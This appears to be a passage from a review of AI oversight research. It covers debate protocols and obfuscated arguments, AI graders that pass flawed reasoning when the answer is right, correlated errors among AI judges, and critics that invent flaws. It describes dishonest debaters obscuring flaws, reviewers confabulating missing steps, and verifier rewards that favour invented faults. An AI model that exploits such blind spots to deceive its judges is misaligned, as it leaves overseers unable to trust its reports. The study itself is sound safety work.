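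Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that the number is prime because it has no factor below some well-chosen value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to show which one. That would be easy for 221, which is divisible by 13, but it is far harder for RSA-2048.

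Barnes and Christiano do not expect this argument to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The honest debater had no similar explanation to offer against the physics arguments.

The judge cannot reject every long argument whose critic says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same of a sound argument. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it and another who doubts it without naming a faulty step. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and "almost always correct" if it is obfuscated. The judge will therefore either accept some flawed arguments or reject some sound ones.

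The honest arguments in these debates were also long. Some contained around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. Even if a judge is 99% sure of each of 40 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only 67%.

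Experts often know an answer from experience and have to construct a separate, longer argument for a lay judge. That argument can be sound without being faithful, meaning that it isn't the expert's real reason for the belief. A judge therefore can't spot obfuscation by checking whether an argument is faithful, because honest debaters also give unfaithful arguments.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few. For example, if a 40-step argument fails only when at least 10 steps are bad, checking 10 different steps at random gives a better than 95% chance of finding a bad one in an argument that fails.

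The evidence for obfuscation in practice comes from debates between people about a few physics problems, and Barnes and Christiano give no figure for how often it happens. In a later comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Prover-estimator debate

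Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, says how likely its claims are to be true:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
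4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

The prover gains points if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction, with larger errors counting for more. In the last round, the human's verdict determines how wrong the estimate was. In earlier rounds, the score depends on whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability it gave for the claim they support.

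Suppose the prover defends a false claim with 10 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover challenges one of these estimates as too low, and a human judges whether that subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.1 points if it is, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points otherwise. On average the prover gains nothing, even though the estimator never found the false subclaim.

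Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator can ensure that lying gains the prover almost nothing on average, without needing vastly more computation than the prover. The computation required rises roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the proof assumes a small, fixed number of subclaims per round and handles long arguments by adding rounds. The proof also shows only that such an estimator exists, because its method for constructing one needs the true answers and so couldn't be run on a hard problem.

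An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρ × ε, so a low ρ means a stable argument.

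Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a 40-step proof that depends on every step, ρ is 40, because a 1-in-40 doubt about each step can be enough to undermine the whole proof. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal rises steeply with ρ.

The protocol rejects even a sound case if the prover has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure because a dishonest prover still gains nothing. Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the original examples, where the problem was to tell long sound arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always be safe by rejecting both. Barnes also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any proof that requires all its steps to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues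 suggest using a proof checker for mathematics instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often other questions have stable arguments.

The two models must also have similar abilities. Irving explained in the same discussion that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, since a much stronger prover could steer the argument in ways the estimator could not counter. Finally, the guarantee applies to average scores over many questions, so it can make honesty the better strategy during training but does not ensure that the verdict in any single debate is correct.

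The first version of the proof had a hidden flaw. It defined stability in a way that made the main theorem fail. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later joined the paper as co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried and failed to train Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with the protocol, using questions about long reading passages. The smallest model's accuracy as estimator stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero at every model size. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

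Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and say that small scale does not fully explain it. But models that cannot split a claim sensibly are a poor test of that idea. The debates were also short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou do not think the result refutes the theory. Irving makes a related criticism of other experiments since 2020, which he thinks were too underpowered to detect obfuscation.

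## Can another model find bad reasoning behind a right answer?

A model reviewing an argument can often solve the problem itself and check whether the answers agree. This exposes most arguments with wrong answers, but it does not catch one like the pupil's cancellation of the 6s in 16/64, where only the method is wrong. Such arguments may be common. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rated the reasoning as flawed behind 50–69% of their correct answers. The share depends on the study's pass mark, and larger models probably do better.

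### Planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether reviewers can find such flaws. They took maths problems with correct worked solutions, ranging from grade-school word problems to competition questions, and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. This gave them 1,001 flawed solutions of four kinds. Suppose a class has 24 students, half of them are reading, a third are playing board games, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 4, and the four flaws would look like this:

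- **Missing premise:** the question no longer gives the class size or the fractions, but the solution uses them anyway.
- **Shuffled steps:** the solution starts with 24 − 20 = 4 and only later works out where the 20 comes from.
- **Missing step:** the solution never adds 12 and 8, so the 20 appears from nowhere.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution says the answer must be 4 because 4 is the only number that completes the class.

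Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Any mark below 3 for a flawed solution counted as a detection. One control set contained the original sound solutions, and the other contained solutions with bad reasoning and wrong answers.

Nine reasoning models graded all three sets and also solved the problems themselves: DeepSeek R1; OpenAI's o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5; and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller version of the test, 195 American adults each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions, and earned a bonus for every correct response.

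| | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Passed a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Rejected a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Rejected a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, o1 scored lowest at 25.2%, followed by GPT-5 at 51.6% and DeepSeek R1 at 53.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%. Most models caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. The models wrote more text when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so lack of effort does not explain the misses. People, by contrast, took less time to grade than to solve.

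Unlike the people, the models also graded competition questions, on which they did worse, so the comparison makes people look somewhat better than they would on equal terms. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, which suggests that they caught some of the flawed ones only because they graded harshly in general. Claude Fable 5 was better than the participants at both passing sound solutions and rejecting flawed ones. But the models lack the human balance between solving and grading. People's detection rate was only about 6 percentage points below their solving rate, while o1's was about 70 points below.

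An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written the wrong-answer controls, so the graders might have rejected them for their style rather than their errors. Sun and colleagues therefore had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. Five of the models still rejected 89% to nearly 100% of these.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a right answer makes the reviewer more likely to accept the steps that lead to it. They had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' chains of thought, or summaries of them where the developer hides the full text. Many graders first solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then either overlooked the flaw or noticed something odd and made an excuse for it. These excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

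The classification agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time, but individual cases show the behaviour more clearly. In one, GPT-5.4 graded a shuffled solution to a problem about a man watching a 52-hour television show. The solution used several days' totals before calculating them. The model recalculated every value, found that they matched, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks.

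In another problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, so he has 20 trucks. In the circular solution, the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20" by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The solution includes the fact that 20, "when doubled to represent cars", completes the set of 60, but it doesn't show how to get 20.

GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It wrote that the student's explanation was equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, which gives 3*t* = 60 and *t* = 20, and dismissed the invented principles as a matter of style. The student wrote no such equation. Astra is partly right, because the solution does state a condition that 20 satisfies, but Astra supplied the derivation that the student was supposed to give.

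DeepSeek R1 went further when grading a solution to a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The solution correctly finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25, without subtracting the 15. R1's output identified the gap but explained it by saying the student must have used the 15 miles "internally", and it gave the solution full marks.

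This is confabulation by the reviewer. R1 gave a plausible account of the student's thinking, but its only evidence was the right answer, which the student could have copied or guessed. Astra similarly based its justification on mathematics it added itself. Both reviews would be hard to audit because the mathematics in them is correct. A reader would have to go back to the student's solution to see that the credited step is missing, just as Ou's readers would have needed the user's original request.

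These reviews are unsound assessments of what the student wrote. Whether they are also unfaithful depends on what produced the marks, which a reader can't tell from the text of a review.

### Evidence from inside the models

Sun and colleagues looked for the bias inside four open-weight models with the same weakness. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probe to distinguish sound solutions that a model had passed from flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed.

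Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of the reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, since the sound solutions in its training examples were always the ones the model had accepted. Such a probe would fail wherever the verdict was wrong.

A second probe avoids this problem because its training included flawed solutions that the model had passed. It was still close to chance on those solutions in GPT-oss-20B. In the breakdown by type of flaw, however, a probe with this wider training classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the model rejected only 23%. The activations therefore seem to have contained a usable sign of shuffled steps that did not affect the model's verdict. The difference was much smaller for missing steps, where the probe classified 57% as flawed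 and the model rejected 41%.

The researchers also used *patching*, which replaces some of a model's activations with activations from a different input. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. They recorded the activations that this wrong answer produced, then inserted them while the model read the original solution. This changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts to rejections, depending on the model.

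The right answer therefore helped cause many false acceptances. This does not show that it had kept the models from detecting the flaw, since a patched model may reject a solution only because the answer now looks wrong. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it cited a wrong coefficient that the researchers had introduced, not the circular argument. A better measure would be how often patched models identify the original flaw.

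### Process reward models

Developers also train models to check reasoning. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary grader judges the whole solution at once. A right answer should be less likely to bias the step scores, since most steps come before the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested three such models and Jev, a classifier that reads a whole solution and returns a probability for each possible mark without writing any text. The four rejected 70–94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 42–68% of those with right answers. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 91% of circular solutions but 49% of solutions with a missing step. When it missed a flaw, its lowest step score averaged above 0.8, much as it did for sound solutions.

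One likely reason is that a missing step leaves nothing to score. Each remaining step may look fine by itself, even though one of them doesn't follow from the step before it. A model that gives too little weight to earlier steps will miss the error.

The training labels may also contribute. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, then label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. If 9 out of 10 do, the step is rated as good. But a strong model can repair a bad step or fill a gap as it continues, so a flawed step can also get a good label. Sun and colleagues suggest that process reward models acquire the answer confirmation bias in this way, though they did not test this.

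*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies imbalanced training data as another cause. Even a flawed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error, so correct steps can far outnumber incorrect ones. If 95% of steps are correct, a model that approves every step is right 95% of the time. The study finds that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The problem extends beyond mathematics. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, both process reward models and general language models were markedly less accurate on flawed reasoning than on sound reasoning.

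### Real flaws or grading conventions?

A teacher might reasonably give full marks to a solution whose lines are out of order or that skips an easy subtraction, so some of the models' misses may reflect only a difference in how strictly to mark.

This objection is weak for shuffled steps. The instructions included a shuffled solution as an example and gave it 1 mark out of 3, so a grader that awarded 3 was not following them. The objection is stronger for missing steps, because the instructions penalised "logical leaps" but gave no example of a missing step, and people were also close to chance on these solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader, ProofGrader, that made the opposite mistake and heavily marked down proofs for omitting trivial steps, where human graders would have given high partial credit.

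A reviewer that fills the gap and confirms the answer helps someone who only wants to know how far apart Henry's stops were, but not someone who wants to know whether the student understood the problem. Filling gaps also doesn't protect the reader when the reviewer can't solve the problem, which is when the reader most needs to rely on the argument.

Missing premises and circular reasoning are harder to dismiss as conventions. A solution that uses a number nobody supplied has no basis, even if it is neatly set out. The models' high scores on circular reasoning may overstate their ability to detect it, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote those solutions in a pompous academic style that could itself have led the models to flag them.

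Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested errors that count as errors under any convention. They generated solutions to equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5, whose answer is −6, and checked every step with exact arithmetic. Some solutions contained one algebra mistake that carried through to a wrong answer. In others, the researchers kept the mistake but restored the right answer at the end, so a solution might go from 2*x* = −10 to *x* = −6.

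A right final answer made these errors little or no harder to catch. On solutions in the usual form, GPT-oss-20B rejected 98% of the flawed ones whether the final answer was right or wrong, and Qwen3-14B rejected 83% in both cases. This is evidence that these two models, at least, do not generally miss errors just because the final answer is right. However, the test was easier than it looks, because restoring the right answer creates a second error. For example, *x* = −6 does not follow from 2*x* = −10.

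The same models did badly when the solutions took a valid but unusual route, such as doubling both sides of the equation first. GPT-oss-20B rejected 72% of these flawed solutions with right answers but also 76% of the sound ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. Additional training with written explanations led it to accept 95% of the sound solutions, up from 24%, but to reject only 57% of the flawed ones, down from 72%.

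A model may correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that research on AI oversight has focused mostly on whether judges reject flawed solutions, and much less on whether they identify the true flaw. On Mazdarani and Toxtli's unusual solutions with right answers, GPT-oss-20B identified the first bad step only 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues counted any score below 3 as a detection, so a grader that deducted a point for wordiness would have been credited with detecting a circular argument.

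The range of 25% to 83% therefore mostly measures how often models penalise gaps, disorder and empty argument, not how often they catch false statements. When models miss these flaws, some of the misses are matters of convention. In others, the model fails to follow the instructions or to notice that an argument has no support.

### Adding more reviewers

An obvious remedy is to use several reviewers. Suppose each one misses 20% of flawed arguments. If their misses are independent, two reviewers both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But reviewers may tend to miss the same flaws. If each misses a share *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

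*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the flaws, three times the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent. The second reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that the first one missed. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 20%, so the second reviewer catches no additional flaws.

Catching 88% of flaws also requires acting on every objection. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound arguments and these errors are independent, at least one of the two will object to 19% of sound arguments. A majority vote among more reviewers reduces false objections but lets through any flaw that most of them miss.

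Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey research:

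9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies helped little. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60, while pairs from the same developer averaged about 0.44.

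Larger studies of multiple-choice questions also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Shared errors are still a problem for review, though, because a judge that chose the same wrong answer will mark it as correct.

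Better models do not necessarily solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) examined 130 models and found that their mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B as right on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

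Newer judges also share errors, even when their designs differ greatly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, which writes no reasoning, with three language models on 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, where independent errors would have given about 50%. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated human rating habits could explain some of this pattern, so not every shared departure from the human label is a mistake.

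None of these studies measured how often two reviewers miss the same bad step behind a right answer, but there is reason to expect their misses to be highly correlated. If reviewers judge a solution by solving the problem themselves, the strong ones will all get the same right answer and have the same reason to pass the solution. All nine models in Sun and colleagues' study did have trouble with missing steps.

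Asking one model several times is cheaper, but it mainly removes random errors. When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote over seven samples from GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy in judging the steps of unusual solutions fell from 54% to 31%. For solutions in the usual form, the same method raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 86% to nearly 100%.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had a model grade competition proofs by writing a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judging how fair those defences were, with more attention to the promising or uncertain ones. This method consistently did better than a majority vote over 16 samples, and its agreement with expert marks was 26% higher than ProofGrader's. A model that must argue for a 2 has to look for faults, even if it would otherwise give a 7. But the same model writes all the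 defences, so a flaw it cannot detect may be missing from all of them.

### Comparing two answers

A reviewer could also compare a suspect answer with an alternative. This might be easier than judging one answer alone, because the reviewer can focus on where the two differ. Wang and colleagues tested this with ReFACT, a set of 1,001 science questions and answers from the Reddit forum r/AskScience. For each answer, they had a model create a false version by negating a claim or swapping a technical term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". People then kept only the plausible false versions.

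GPT-4o judged single answers correctly 67% of the time, but when it saw the true and false versions together, it picked out the false one 60% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of alleged errors that are real, fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 67% to 50%, no better than chance, while Gemma-3-12B's rose from 65% to 71%. Researchers have often seen AI judges prefer whichever answer comes first or second, which might explain part of the drops.

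When Wang and colleagues told the models that an answer contained an error and asked them to mark it, GPT-4o found 47% of the swapped terms and Llama-3.3-70B found 13%. Among 5,826 wrong attempts by the Gemma and Llama models, 61% marked words unrelated to the real error, often a prominent scientific term that was correct. All the models in this test are now old, and current ones may do better.

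## Do AI critics invent flaws, and who checks the critic?

A language model asked to find faults in an argument can usually produce some, even if the argument has none. A false objection can sound as convincing as a real one, and a reader who cannot check the argument may not be able to check the objection either. Researchers noticed this problem in the first AI critics.

### Early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to criticise short summaries. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

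People looked for faults in summaries, with or without eight suggestions from the model. Those who saw the suggestions reported about 50% more faults. The extra objections could have been false, so some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the objections valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so in the writers' opinion, people working alone also made many invalid objections.

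These figures cover only objections that a person had decided to submit, whereas the model had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one. In an early attempt to have a model check a critic, Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether a critique was valid and helpful, and used its predictions to sort the critiques.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, record each bug and then rank several critiques of the code. OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT. The contractors could check the critiques against the recorded bugs. When there was no known bug, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

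CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than they did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false or trivial objections. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false objections than it did, but more than contractors working without it.

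The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT responses that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" responses that poorly 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore found errors that people missed, but about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating. Some of those reports may have described real but minor faults.

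### Recent critics

Newer critics still make false objections. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on chip-design code and found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every bug, so the researchers also checked the reasons given in 1,309 correct detections. Most of the reasons identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy and correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them.

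Some false objections come from misreading the argument. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an LLM reviewer checked small diagrams showing how premises support or block a conclusion. It found nearly all the planted defects but also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. It sometimes mistook a blocking premise for a supporting one. Its verdict changed on 6.2% of the correct diagrams when the researchers repeated the same request.

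*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, giving confident explanations based on unstated requirements or speculation about how the program might fail.

Telling a critic to be stricter does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave models extra instructions for checking whether legal citations supported the claims attached to them. The models caught more bad citations, but their rate of false objections to good ones rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. Adding another critic can also make a review worse. In one case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), a code reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic assigned to challenge the review endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own.

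Some AI critics are too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that AI models used to verify answers generally lean towards accepting them. Exceptions include AceMath-7B-RM, which in one test accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. Which error is more common probably depends on the model, the task and the instructions.

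### A reward for the right score

Training critics to give more accurate verdicts does not ensure that the flaws they report are real. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek found this problem while training a model to write and check mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

They began with a critic called a verifier, which lists the faults in a proof and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with fatal flaws scores 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training. As long as the verifier followed the required format, its reward was

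1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the mathematician's.

This reward ignores the faults the verifier lists. Suppose a mathematician scores a proof 0.5 because it omits a detail. A verifier that overlooks the omission, invents another fault and also scores the proof 0.5 earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that finds the omission but considers it fatal scores the proof 0 and earns only 0.5. Training would therefore favour the invented fault over the real one, much as rewards for correct final answers can favour bogus steps.

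### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues responded by adding meta-verification, which checks whether the faults a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce their ratings. The possible ratings were:

- **0** if all the alleged faults are false;
- **0.5** if only some are false, or if they are all real but the report words them badly or gives the wrong score for them;
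- **1** otherwise, including when the report alleges no faults.

The verifier's new reward was

(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × the meta-verifier's rating.

If the meta-verifier rates the reports in the example correctly, the report with the invented fault now earns 1 × 0 = 0. The report that found the omission but scored the proof too harshly earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A report that found the omission and gave the proof 0.5 would earn 1.

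After this training, the average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, both quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were also part of the training reward, so the verifier may have learned partly to write reports that this particular model rates highly. Ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence, but Shao and colleagues do not report any for the improved verifier.

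Human experts did check other parts of the system. Shao and colleagues say their automatic labels for proofs agreed well with expert judgement, though they give no figure. Mathematicians also marked the final system's competition proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The system had selected these proofs using its own checks, and the proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that proofs that passed that many checks were usually sound, but it doesn't show how often the verifier objected to sound proofs.

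Meta-verification also doesn't catch faults that the verifier misses. Its instructions require the meta-verifier to accept the analysis in any report that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. During training, the other part of the reward covers this case, because a verifier that gives 1 to a proof that deserves 0 earns nothing. This works only because a correct score is available for comparison.

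Shao and colleagues used the same method to train a model to assess its own proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, a model had tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the quality of the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn 0.24 by describing the proof's faults accurately, but earned nothing if it called the proof perfect.

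### Labels without mathematicians

As the system improved, it wrote proofs whose errors took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring of new training examples:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report that alleges a fault *m* times. The report counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the reports that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
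4. If none of the reports contains a confirmed fault, the proof receives 1.
5. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

Suppose *k* is 2 and a proof has eight reports. Five give it 1, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both reports that gave 0, the proof is labeled 0, even though most of the reports list no flaws. If it confirms only one of those two, the proof is discarded or goes to a mathematician. If it confirms none of the three critical reports, the proof is labeled 1.

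This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. But a flawed proof gets a perfect score if none of the reports mentions the flaw. Training the verifier on that label may then reinforce its tendency to miss such flaws.

Extra computation sometimes helps more when a model writes several independent reviews than when it criticises one. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a model to label the steps of mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect. In one version, the model criticised and revised its own first review. In another, it wrote 16 independent reviews, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. Both methods produced better training data than a single review, but voting on each step helped most. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single review. The comparison is a limited test of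 DeepSeek's method, because the self-critic had no special training on expert ratings and wrote far fewer reviews.

### When most arguments are sound

Even a fairly accurate critic can make more false objections than valid ones if most of the arguments it reads are sound. For example, if 20 of 200 arguments are flawed, a critic that catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly objects to 15% of the 180 sound ones will make 16 valid objections and 27 false ones.

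Now add a second check that keeps 90% of the valid objections and removes 80% of the false ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Critic alone | Critic and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objections | 16 | 14.4 |
| False objections | 27 | 5.4 |
| Share of objections that are valid | 37% | 73% |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 4 | 5.6 |

The second check nearly doubles the share of objections that are valid. It prevents 21.6 false objections but lets through 1.6 more flawed arguments. It is worth using unless accepting a flawed argument is at least 13.5 times as harmful as raising a false objection, which it might be if the argument is about whether a bridge is safe.

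The share of valid objections also depends on how many arguments are flawed. If 100 of the 200 were flawed, the same critic without a second check would make 80 valid objections and 15 false ones, so 84% would be valid. Tests with equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments can therefore make a critic's objections look more trustworthy than they are in ordinary use.

The example assumes that the critic names a real fault whenever it objects to a flawed argument. But *RTLReviewBench* found that a critic can reject something faulty for an invented reason. An accurate second check would throw out that objection and let the flawed argument through. If 4 of the critic's 16 correct rejections rested on invented reasons, and the second check treated them like other false objections, 8.4 flawed arguments would be accepted instead of 5.6.

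### The regress of checkers

The second check can also be wrong, so one might add a third or a fourth. If a third check had the same accuracy as the second and made independent errors, about 92% of the remaining objections would be valid, but about 7 of the 20 flawed arguments would go undetected.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because different models often make the same mistakes and a false objection that has survived one check is probably more convincing than average. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw that could help an attacker decrypt messages. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

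False reports like this can overwhelm the people who have to check them. The same paper notes that the maintainers of curl, a popular data-transfer program, permanently stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, recommends treating an AI critic's objection as a lead for a person to investigate. It also warns that a critic's failure to find a fault does not show that an argument is correct, because the critic may share the mistaken belief behind the argument.

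The regress can end if a person or a program can easily settle one of the checks. Shao and colleagues thought meta-verification would work because they expected checking a reported fault to be easier than finding one. How much easier it is depends on what the critic has to provide.

### Objections with a witness

A *witness* is something specific that shows an error and that a judge can check without understanding the whole argument. For example, the number 23 is a witness against the digit-sum argument about 221, because 23 is prime and its digits also sum to 5. For a program, a witness might be an input that produces the wrong output. A vague complaint that an argument lacks rigour gives the judge nothing specific to check.

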